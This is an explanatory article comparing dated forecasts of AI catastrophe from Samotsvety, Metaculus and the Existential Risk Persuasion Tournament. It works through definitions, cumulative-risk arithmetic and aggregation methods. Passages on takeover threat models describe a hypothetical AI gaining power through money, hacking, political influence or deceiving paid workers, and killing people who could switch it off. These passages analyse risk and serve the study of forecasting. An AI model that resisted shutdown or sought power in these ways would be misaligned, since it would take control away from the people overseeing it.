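# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by target year: Samotsvety, Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

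## What a catastrophe forecast with a deadline says

A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or take control away from it, before a stated date. Most published forecasts run to 2100, and a single number for the century doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. Three sets of forecasts cover several dates, or enough related questions, to indicate whether most of the risk falls in the coming decades or later.

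Samotsvety is a small forecasting group. It began as a team on the forecasting site INFER and then recruited people with strong records, mostly from another site, Good Judgment Open. In 2022 its members published forecasts of AI takeover and AI-caused existential catastrophe, and in 2024 they published a ten-year forecast.

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and make forecasts. Since 2018, users have been forecasting in its *Ragnarök Question Series* whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, whether AI would cause it, and how much of humanity would survive.

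The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, the participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier, mostly short-range tournaments. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

### Five outcomes

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote a chance of "doom" mean literal human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation. A forecasting question needs a more precise test, and the questions here use five different ones.

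| Outcome | What has to happen | Who forecasts it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | AI systems pursuing unintended goals gain control and disempower humanity, whether or not people die | Samotsvety |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential | Samotsvety |
| Global catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years (XPT: more than 10%) | Metaculus, XPT |
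| Near-extinction | A global catastrophe after which the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years | Metaculus |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out or fewer than 5,000 people remain | XPT |

The three outcomes defined by deaths are nested. Near-extinction is a global catastrophe by definition. Extinction by 2100 implies both milder outcomes, but showing this takes some arithmetic because the XPT's extinction threshold, a population below 5,000, doesn't specify how fast the population must fall. If a population of eight billion lost less than 10% in every five-year period from 2025 to 2100, more than 1.6 billion people would remain, far above the threshold. If it lost no more than 95% in each of three 25-year periods, at least a million would remain, which is also far above it.

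A coherent forecaster never gives extinction a higher probability than near-extinction, or near-extinction a higher probability than global catastrophe. Crowds are not always coherent in this way. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of forecasting sites, records a moment when traders on the prediction market Manifold put 55% on an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people and 56% on one killing at least 10,000.

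The forecasts differ in how they measure a catastrophe and when they attribute it to AI. The XPT counts deaths, while the Metaculus forecast counts the fall in population, so births during the five years offset some of the deaths. In the Ragnarök series, an AI catastrophe is one "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI systems. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a Metaculus question with the XPT's extinction threshold, instead attributes the event to AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI. A catastrophe caused by a terrorist who could design a pathogen only with an AI's help plausibly meets that test but may well fail the Ragnarök one.

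Existential catastrophe and takeover do not fit into this nested set of categories. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. Everyone could live through such an event, and a plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

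An AI takeover need not involve mass death, because killing is only one way to get power. Carlsmith lists many others, including money, hacking, political influence, and human workers whom the system pays or deceives. He thinks a system's main route could be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. He draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which are powerless next to humans even though no single human rules the world.

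Some XPT teams argued similarly, for a different purpose. In the rationales that Hadshar summarised with the Forecasting Research Institute, one team thought that AIs involving themselves in human affairs would aim "to control and not destroy". Others noted that hunting down people on small islands and in jungle villages would take an AI a lot of effort and gain it very little. These are reasons to forecast a low probability of extinction but not of takeover, so we should expect a gap between the XPT's extinction forecasts and a takeover forecast even when the forecasters agree about AI.

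Takeover and mass death surely overlap. XPT teams pointed out that an AI system has a motive to kill people who could still switch it off, and that one that wanted the planet's resources badly enough might kill people as a side effect. How much the two outcomes overlap is a separate forecast.

Whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe is also a matter of judgement. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise, since someone who expected the AIs to build a good future would reject it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues worked with sceptics and worried experts in 2023. They counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a booming machine-run economy would not count.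 Samotsvety's existential question also covers outcomes other than takeover, since it includes any existential catastrophe that AI causes, even if humans stay in charge of the AI.

### From a cumulative probability to a date

A forecast with a deadline gives a cumulative probability, F(t), which is the chance that the event happens between the day of the forecast and the year t. F is zero on the day of the forecast and can only rise or stay level as t increases. A forecast for 2100 includes the risk up to 2050, so adding it to a forecast for 2050 would count that earlier risk twice.

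Three quantities follow from F, and each answers a different question about timing. How much of the century's risk has fallen by year t is

F(t) / F(2100).

This share is also the probability that the event happens by year t, given that it happens by 2100. A forecaster can estimate it directly by assuming that a catastrophe will happen by 2100 and forecasting when.

For the chance that the event happens between years a and b, given that it has not happened by year a, the formula is

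(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)).

The numerator is the probability that the event happens in the interval. The denominator excludes cases in which it happened before year a, since someone in year a can rule those out.

Intervals of different lengths are still hard to compare, which is what the annual rate is for. It is the constant yearly chance that would produce the same interval risk:

1 − [(1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a))]^(1/(b − a)).

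The fraction in square brackets is the chance of getting from a to b without the event. Taking its (b − a)th root gives the chance of getting through one year, and subtracting that from 1 gives the yearly risk.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives an event a 4% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100.

| | 2025–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the century's risk | 40% | 60% |
| Chance, given survival to the start | 4% | 6.25% |
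| Annual rate | about 0.16% | about 0.13% |

This forecaster places sixty per cent of the risk after 2050, but a year before 2050 is still more dangerous on average than a year after it, because the later period is twice as long. The share of risk after 2050 shows how much of the danger will arrive after today's institutions have had decades to adapt, while the average risk per year is more useful for deciding how worried to be about next year.

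A constant annual rate provides a benchmark for the share of the risk that falls before 2050. If the forecaster had spread the same 10% at a constant rate through 2100, about 3.5% would have fallen by 2050, or roughly 35% of the total. A higher share implies a higher average annual rate before 2050 than after. The benchmark rises with the total risk. At a constant rate that reaches 90% by 2100, about 60% of the risk falls before 2050, because the event has often already happened by then, leaving fewer cases in which it could happen later.

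The annual rate is an average, so it does not show how the risk is spread over time. A forecaster who puts all of the 4% in the 2040s has a rate of zero until 2040 and about 0.41% a year for the next decade. A reader who knows only the total and the two dates cannot tell that view from one of steady danger since 2025. Deadlines also do not usually mark a turning point in the world. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the answer, and he says that his main arguments do not depend on the period.

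The choice of 2100 matters because it sets the total that the shares divide up. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median forecast of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among worried experts. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried experts. The wider set accounts for some of that convergence, but the sceptics also spread their risk more evenly over the millennium, while the worried experts concentrated theirs before 2100. For a sceptic of this kind, the share of "the century's risk" that falls by 2050 is therefore a share of a very small total.

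The arithmetic also assumes a single coherent forecaster. Groups usually publish a median or some kind of average for each date, and the ratio of two medians may not match the view of anyone in the group.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many of the published numbers carry a condition. Samotsvety's members, for instance, forecast existential catastrophe from AI "conditional on AGI being developed by 2070". AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply. Such a number covers only the futures in which AGI arrives in time. Turning it into an ordinary, unconditional forecast takes the chance of AGI by 2070 and also the risk in the futures without it:

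P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if AGI by 2070) × P(AGI by 2070) + P(catastrophe, if no AGI by 2070) × P(no AGI by 2070).

Suppose the invented forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 20% if AGI arrives by 2070, gives that arrival a 50% chance, and sees no risk otherwise. Her unconditional forecast is still 10%, as before. A reader who overlooked the condition would divide her 4% for 2050 by 20% and conclude that a fifth of the risk comes before 2050, when dividing by 10% gives the correct share of two fifths.

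The missing number is often a guess. To compare the XPT with an estimate from the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose forecast assumed AGI, Hadshar needed a chance of AGI by 2070. Hadshar estimated it by assuming that the probability rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. This gave a 5.8% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but a different assumption about how the probability rises would change that figure.

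A survey that many XPT participants answered after the tournament shows the size of the effect. The superforecasters among them gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. If one person held both estimates about the same event, that person could put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, since a higher chance would push the unconditional risk above 0.225%. Neither assumption quite holds. The survey did not define "extinction", whereas the tournament had set the threshold at 5,000 survivors.

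A condition of the form "barring an earlier catastrophe" usually changes a forecast less. Samotsvety's takeover forecast excludes futures in which a disaster strikes before the arrival of what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands how power would help it. If the chance of such a disaster is 5%, and the disaster would rule out a later takeover, then a conditional forecast of 10% becomes an unconditional 9.5%. The correction is large only for someone who expects war or disease to wreck civilisation first.

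Metaculus users estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. The chance of such a catastrophe comes from a separate question on the site, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018). Taken alone, a high estimate for AI as the cause could mean that a user thinks AI is very dangerous or that they think everything else is very safe.

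## Samotsvety's forecasts and what they say about timing

Samotsvety has published only one dated probability of AI takeover, which is for 2100. Anyone who wants a figure for 2030 or 2050 has to infer it from the group's forecasts of when AGI will arrive and from a later forecast about a much smaller disaster.

### The 2022 survey

The survey grew out of Eli Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%, which Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, thought was too low. Lifland mentioned in passing that when the group discussed Carlsmith's report, almost every member seemed to give at least a 5% chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. A reader asked for proper numbers. The FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, had separately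 asked for forecasts on three questions of its own, and Lifland surveyed the group on both requests together in September 2022.

Eleven members answered. Samotsvety also gave a separate aggregate for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members are concerned about AI catastrophe.

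| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

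The five gave a lower probability of takeover than the whole group because they thought AGI less dangerous; they were slightly more confident that it would arrive this century. Dividing the probability of takeover by the probability of transformative AI gives the risk if the technology arrives, which is roughly 31% for the whole group and 16% for the five. The Future Fund gave 15% on a question similar to Samotsvety's on existential catastrophe, but counted only catastrophes from losing control of AGI. It also expected AGI later than Samotsvety did, with a 20% chance by January 2043 and 60% by 2100.

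The members had no time to write up their reasons, so the only worked example is Lifland's own estimate of 35%. He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

- 80% that APS systems are feasible by 2100
- 85% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 75% that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that merely look good enough to deploy
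- 90% that some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage
- 80% that this permanently disempowers humanity
- 95% that the outcome is an existential catastrophe

Lifland thought further reflection could move his estimate to anywhere between 10% and 90%. Only the first item on his list includes a date. The other five concern what happens once the systems are feasible, so the method gives a total probability for the century but doesn't show how the risk is distributed over time.

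### What the 2022 answers imply about dates

It is easy to misread the 38% as a forecast for 2070. That deadline applies to AGI's arrival, and the catastrophe can come at any later time, even after 2100. The group did not publish a chance of AGI by 2070, but it must lie between its figures for late 2042 and for 2100. Multiplying each of those by the 38% gives:

0.38 × 0.32 ≈ 12%

0.38 × 0.73 ≈ 28%

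The group's answers therefore imply a roughly 12% to 28% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and an AI catastrophe happens at some point, before or after that year. The same calculation for the five gives about 6% to 18%. Neither range includes the risk if AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

The AGI forecasts don't limit how early a takeover could come, either. The members gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, which is more than the 25% they gave to takeover by 2100. The published aggregates are consistent with all of the takeover risk falling before 2043, or none of it. Lifland's remark about 2070 is some evidence that most members placed a fair amount of risk before then, since 5% is a fifth of 25%. But he was giving his impression of a discussion, and "at least 5%" could describe a member who thought 6% or one who thought 60%.

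Estimating the timing of the takeover risk requires further assumptions. If any takeover would come soon after AGI, and AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, then the takeover risk has the same timing as AGI. On the 2022 figures, about 44% of the risk (32/73) would fall by late 2042. For the five, the share would be 34%, since they expected AGI somewhat later. No member forecast these shares, and both assumptions are open to doubt. An early AGI could well be more dangerous than a late one, because people would have had less time to learn how to control it.

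### The 2023 update on AGI

Four months later, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) reported new forecasts from eight members of the group, made at the request of the research group Epoch. These forecasts provide better data for this calculation.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of AGI | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Range | 20–40% | 44–75% | 67–93% |

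On average, the members gave AGI a 50% chance by 2041. In September they had given it a 32% chance by late 2042, and now they gave it nearly the same chance by 2030. Yagudin and colleagues described the old figures as "a bit lower", which understates a shift of about twelve years. They attributed the change to spending more time on the question, gaining experience with the newest AI systems, and relying less on general base rates and more on thinking through AI progress year by year. They also warned that the 2030 figure depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan.

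Some of the shift may come from a new definition of AGI, which now meant a system that could pass a Turing test against humans who are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts, with judges who try hard to identify the AI. One commenter objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it could transform the economy or overpower humanity, and that an AI that passed might be too expensive to matter and might not seek power. Yagudin replied that the forecasters were told to follow the spirit of the definition.

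If takeover risk follows AGI without delay, 38% (31/81) of the century's risk falls before 2030 on these figures, and 78% (63/81) before 2050. With the 2022 total of 25%, that means about a 10% chance of takeover by 2030 and 19% by 2050. Members' estimates of the danger from AGI range from 3% to 91.5%, but the danger cancels out of the shares as long as each member thinks AGI equally dangerous at every date. The share before 2050 ranges from 62% to 96% across the eight members' individual forecasts.

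A delay between AGI and takeover matters much more. With linear interpolation between the published dates, a ten-year lag lowers the share before 2050 from 78% to about 61% and the share before 2030 to zero. A twenty-year lag lowers the share before 2050 to about 42%, close to what a constant annual rate would give. The forecasts therefore support weighting the risk towards the first half of the century only if takeover follows AGI within a decade or so, and they provide almost no information about the risk before 2030.

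The curve-fitting matters less. David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to Epoch's literature review, fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers before combining them. He got 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. If there were no lag, these figures would put 66% of the risk before 2050.

### The ten-year forecast of 2024

In October 2024 Samotsvety published forecasts from seven members on sixteen kinds of disaster. They estimated the chance that each would directly kill more than a million people within a single year during the next decade. The estimates were 10% for AI, 12% for a third world war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

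Dividing this 10% by the 2022 figure of 25% doesn't give the share of the century's risk that falls before late 2034, because the two forecasts are about different events. The 10% forecast has a threshold of a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, which is some 800 times lower than the threshold for a global catastrophe. An event can count without AI taking control of anything, and a takeover that killed nobody would not count. A biological weapon that an AI invented and an army used in a world war would count under AI, under biological weapons and under world war.

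The lower threshold includes disasters that don't involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One member gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% with it and 20% without it, for a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. Twelve of those forty percentage points come from futures without superintelligence, where the deaths come from things like AI-powered war or misuse. This forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars count, but another member wasn't sure, so the six people who answered the AI question may not all have been forecasting the same thing. Only four of the seven participants had taken part in 2022.

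The 2024 forecast puts an upper limit on the probability of a takeover that kills many people, but not of one that kills few. A takeover that killed more than a million people in one year before late October 2034 would count toward the broad question, so a coherent forecaster who gives that question 10% can't give such a takeover more than 10%.

Samotsvety has no newer forecast to replace it. In February 2026, the October 2024 survey was still the latest entry on the group's list of posts. Lifland has since worked on the AI 2027 project, which gave roughly a 25% chance that AI systems better than human programmers would arrive in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That forecast is about capability and was not made by Samotsvety.

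### From individual answers to one number

The group published all six answers behind the 10%: 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Readers can therefore check how the group combines them.

Samotsvety combines forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1/9. Multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root gives about 0.108, which converts back to a probability of 0.108/1.108, or 9.7%. In 2022 Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question before taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

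| Method | Result for the six answers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Median | 13% |
| 2022 method: drop the highest and lowest, then geometric mean of odds | 11% |
| 2024 method: geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |

Only the 9.7% figure, a geometric mean, was published. The arithmetic mean of the same answers is 17.3%, nearly twice as high. The geometric mean is lower because it responds to proportional differences. If the member who said 1% had said 0.1% instead, it would have fallen to 6.8%, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 17.2%. This sensitivity helps if the lowest forecaster knows something the others don't, but hurts if they chose 0.1% over 1% arbitrarily. One of the forecasters admitted that their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%.

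*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of two experts who put an event at 10% and 1%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. The 5.5% is correct if one of the experts is right and there is no way to tell which, but averaging is less clearly right if each has seen different evidence. Lifland didn't publish the eleven individual answers from 2022, so nobody outside the group can work out how much the 25% depends on his choice of method.

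### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Samotsvety has an excellent record on short-range questions. Its *Team achievements* page lists first place on INFER in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 its relative score was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up, where lower is better. The page also gives Good Judgment Open Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, for twelve members. Their scores were 18% to 37% lower than the median.

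Samotsvety's forecasts placed in the 98th percentile in an outside contest of fifty questions about 2023, ahead of the combined forecast of the other superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). One member made the forecasts and checked them with the rest of the group. The organiser received the forecasts later and had to trust that they dated from January.

Samotsvety's track record doesn't test its forecasts for 2100. Yagudin and colleagues acknowledge that it comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at forecasting near-term events carries over to distant and radically new ones. Short-range AI forecasts would be a useful intermediate test. When a commenter asked for some, Yagudin said he had written down expectations for the next generation of language models but didn't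 plan to share them on the forum.

The group's membership may also have biased its forecasts. Lifland says that it had no ideological test for new members, and that he had expected plenty of scepticism when they discussed Carlsmith's report. He also concedes that some members joined through social connections, which skewed the group towards effective altruism. The separate figure of 14% was meant to correct for this, and partly does. But it rests on only three answers, after the highest and lowest of five were dropped, which is very little evidence to set against the group's 25%. Several of the five had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining. And the members had gone through the same report together, section by section, over several weeks, so their eleven answers were not independent.

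Lifland ranked the group's aggregates below the estimates of people with good judgement who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith, whose estimate for 2070 had risen from 5% to over 10%. He ranked them above an aggregate of superforecasters, but admitted he was biased on that point. He gave little weight to Metaculus, whose users' answers implied a risk about a tenth as large. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the site's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. That is a reasonable complaint about effort, but Metaculus placed at the 99.5th percentile in the 2023 contest, ahead of Samotsvety.

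## How Metaculus questions combine into a dated risk estimate

A dated forecast of AI catastrophe requires combining four Metaculus questions. Multiplying the forecasts for three questions from the Ragnarök series gives a probability for the century, and the fourth question is used to spread that probability over time. Metaculus publishes the forecast for each question, but any product of those forecasts below is a derived figure.

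### Multiplying through the Ragnarök series

The catastrophe question, opened in October 2018, covers a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The cause question takes such a catastrophe as given, and users forecast whether AI is behind it. The severity question takes an AI catastrophe as given, and users forecast whether it becomes near-extinction. In symbols:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if catastrophe)

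P(AI near-extinction) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(near-extinction, if AI catastrophe)

On Tamay's question, Metaculus users put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 35% in August 2025, 33% in October and 35% in November, the latest reading. In June 2026, they gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 0.0875 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6% for AI near-extinction.

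Older readings give quite different results. The table combines Metaculus figures from October 2024, figures from *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* in early 2025, and the latest readings.

| | October 2024 | Early 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| AI is the cause | 37% | 40% | 25% |
| It becomes near-extinction | 68% | 50% | 30% |
| AI catastrophe (derived) | 11.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
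| AI near-extinction (derived) | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

The derived chance of AI near-extinction fell by about two thirds in under two years, mostly because the forecast on the severity question dropped, going from 68% to a low of 22% in the ten months to August 2025. The number of people forecasting on that question rose from 226 to 329 over the whole period, so the fall may reflect newcomers' views as much as earlier forecasters changing their minds. Either way, a forecast that moves this much in ten months is imprecise.

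Forecasters also disagree widely, which the community prediction doesn't show. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasts on the catastrophe question ranged from 10% to 60%. In one reading of the cause question from Metaculus, the middle half ranged from 10% to 67%. Someone at the low end of both would put AI catastrophe at 1%, and someone at the high end of both at 40%. Different people also answer the two questions. If the users who expect a catastrophe are mostly those who fear AI, the average user's chance of an AI catastrophe is higher than multiplying the community predictions suggests.

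### Spreading the risk over time

Users answering the Metaculus question *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it happen?* (2019) assume that a catastrophe occurs and forecast its date. On that assumption, the community prediction in July 2025 gave a 25% chance of it happening before July 2029, 50% before May 2036 and 75% before the end of 2050. These percentages directly estimate F(t)/F(2100), the share of the risk through 2100 that falls before each date. For Samotsvety, that share had to be derived from assumptions about AGI. Multiplying the percentages by 8.75%, the estimate of F(2100), gives the cumulative risk by each date.

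| Period | Share of the century's risk | Cumulative probability at the end | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to July 2029 | 25% | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| July 2029 to May 2036 | 25% | 4.4% | 0.33% |
| May 2036 to December 2050 | 25% | 6.6% | 0.16% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.05% |

On this curve, the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 4% by mid-2036 and between 6% and 7% by the end of 2050, with about 2% more in the following half-century. About 75% of the risk falls before 2051, compared with roughly 35% if the rate were constant. If a catastrophe is equally likely to lead to near-extinction whenever it comes, the chance of near-extinction is 1.3% by mid-2036 and 2.0% by the end of 2050, with 0.7% more in the following half-century.

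This curve combines readings taken between July 2025 and June 2026 from four Metaculus questions with different forecasters. No Metaculus user forecast the curve itself. Someone using it in December 2026 would need to leave out the part of the first 2.2% that covered months already past.

The timing question is the least actively updated of the four. It had 161 forecasters in both late 2024 and July 2025. By autumn 2025 it had three more, and the median had moved by a month, to April 2036. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* notes that a median may hardly move just because few people are making new predictions. In early 2025, the most likely years in the forecast were 2027 to 2030.

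A related question gives a similar result. In *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300...* (2022), users forecast the date of the last death. The median is in 2046, more than two centuries before the deadline. But the upper quartile moved from 2101 to 2084 as the number of forecasters rose from 66 to 71, so the late part of the distribution depends on very few people.

The gap between Metaculus's AGI and catastrophe dates probably understates how long a catastrophe would lag behind AGI. In June 2026 the quartiles for the first general AI system were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041, and the catastrophe quartiles were four months, three years and nine and a half years later. The timing question assumes a catastrophe this century, which is more likely if AGI comes early, so the assumption shifts the catastrophe dates earlier.

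### Risk by the date of AGI's arrival

In September 2022, Lifland wrote in *Forecasting thread* that he knew of no survey on how AI risk varies with the date of AGI. Within a month, Metaculus had a group of questions on the subject, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022). The community predictions are 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* recorded almost the same figures for the two earlier periods, but 12% and 8% for the two later ones.

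These forecasts are conditional on AGI's arrival, so a high percentage does not by itself mean that early catastrophe is likely. If AGI had a 1% chance of arriving before 2030, the 50% would add only half a percentage point to the total risk. Lifland put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived in 2025–30 and 45% if it arrived after 2060. But he gave AGI only a 37% chance of arriving before 2040, so about 59% of his total risk came from AGI arriving later.

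The next table applies the Metaculus risk levels to Lifland's 2022 AGI dates and to the June 2026 Metaculus dates, with linear interpolation between the quartiles. It counts any AGI arrival after 2040 as happening this century.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Chance of arrival, Lifland 2022 | Share of total risk | Chance of arrival, Metaculus 2026 | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
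| Before 2030 | 50% | 9% | 20% | 30% | 48% |
| 2030–39 | 28% | 28% | 36% | 41% | 37% |
| 2040 or later | 15–16% | 63% | 44% | 29% | 15% |

With the same risk levels, AGI before 2030 accounts for a fifth of the risk under the older AGI timelines and almost half under the newer ones. Most of the concentration of risk in the early years therefore comes from the timelines. The dates in this table are for AGI's arrival, and the catastrophe itself could come much later.

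The total is harder to interpret. Using the 2026 dates, it is about 31%, while the Ragnarök chain gives 8.8% for an AI catastrophe. Whether these figures conflict depends on what the group of questions counts as an existential catastrophe. The term usually includes AI disempowering humanity without killing a tenth of it, and the figures could be compatible if most of the bad futures are like that. But the event may be narrower, because notes by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) list a Metaculus forecast of about 48% for AGI killing more than 95% of humans. If that forecast comes from the same group of questions, the 31% should be compared with the chain's 2.6% for near-extinction, and those two figures are inconsistent.

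The terms for AGI's arrival are clearer. AGI counts as having arrived when Metaculus' question on the first general AI system resolves, though *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* warns that the question's criteria only roughly match what most people would call AGI.

### The record-weighted forecast

Every figure so far is a community prediction. The separate Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records, and for AI it was much lower:

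| | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| AI near-extinction by 2100 | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Near-extinction, if AI catastrophe (derived) | 51% | 55% |

Both risks roughly doubled in fifteen months, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The severity forecast barely changed, so the increase came from a higher forecast probability of an AI catastrophe. After 2024, by contrast, most of the change in the community prediction came from the severity forecast.

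The two aggregates can differ widely at the same moment. For near-extinction from any cause, the chain has given 12.2% with community predictions and 3.7% with the Metaculus Prediction. Part of the gap comes from how the Metaculus Prediction is calculated. Tamay explains in *A Global Catastrophe This Century* that the system also "extremises" a forecast, pushing it further towards 0% or 100%, when many users with strong records agree, so agreement on a low probability makes the forecast even lower.

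Weighting forecasters by their track record improved accuracy only slightly. According to Lifland's 2022 figures, the weighted Metaculus Prediction had a log score of 0.438 on yes-or-no questions at the time they resolved, compared with 0.426 for the community prediction (higher is better). Almost all of these questions were short-range, and the difference is too small to justify ignoring the community figure for 2100. The weighted forecast is most useful for checking whether casual users are pushing the community figure up or down.

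In Tamay's essay, AI accounts for 70% of all near-extinction risk (2.6 of 3.7 percentage points), but a much smaller share of the risk of catastrophe in general. This result has held up better than the essay's absolute risk estimates. Metaculus users have mostly treated AI as the catastrophe that is hardest to survive.

### Do the extinction forecasts fit together?

The question with the most forecasters in this area is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), with around 1,700 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. That is well below the 2.6% for near-extinction from AI alone, but the two forecasts are compatible because a 95% fall in population would still leave up to 400 million people alive.

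The Metaculus question *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below...* (2021) covers the missing step from near-extinction to extinction. Users make their forecasts on the assumption that the population falls below 400 million by 2100. The community prediction was 22% in November 2025. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives a 0.6% chance of extinction after an AI near-extinction, which is within the 1%. The check also works for all causes combined. Users gave a global catastrophe of any kind a 10% chance of killing 95% of humanity, so the probability of near-extinction is 0.35 × 0.10 = 3.5%, and the probability of extinction is 3.5% × 22% = 0.8%.

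So the 2.6% and 1% estimates differ because they are for different events. However, the fit between them is fragile. Only 44 people have forecast the chance that a catastrophe killing 95% of humanity would lead to extinction, and an earlier estimate was 29%, with the middle half of forecasts between 8% and 50%. That question also covers every cause, and an AI able to kill 95% of humanity seems more likely than a plague to kill the rest. If the chance for AI were above 38%, the combined estimate would exceed the 1% limit.

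Other forecasts already violate it, or nearly do. In October 2025, the forecast on lbiii's question was a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. That is consistent with a 1% chance of extinction only if some people are still alive in 2100 in at least half of those futures. Survival from so few is possible, but *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites a meta-analysis in which the median estimate of the smallest viable population, across species, was 4,169.

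The conflict is sharper with will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), which also stood at 2% that month. Metaculus users expect AGI well before 2095, so nearly every case of extinction within five years of AGI would also be extinction by 2100. Yet forecasters gave the narrower event twice the probability of the wider one. Rounding could explain some of this gap, since all three figures are whole percentages, but it can't explain why the five-year question was at 7% in early 2025. A likelier explanation is that the 142 people interested enough in AGI to find that question are more worried than those who answered jzima's.

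### Points that nobody can collect

A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0% will not be alive to lose points if it happens. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy was therefore to enter the lowest possible number, since it earns points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score otherwise. If people forecast this way, the 1% estimate is too low.

But points awarded in 2100 should hardly motivate anyone. One commenter estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists then, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares about the score. Multiplied together, these give about a one in ten thousand chance that the points will matter to that user. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh a reward that unlikely.

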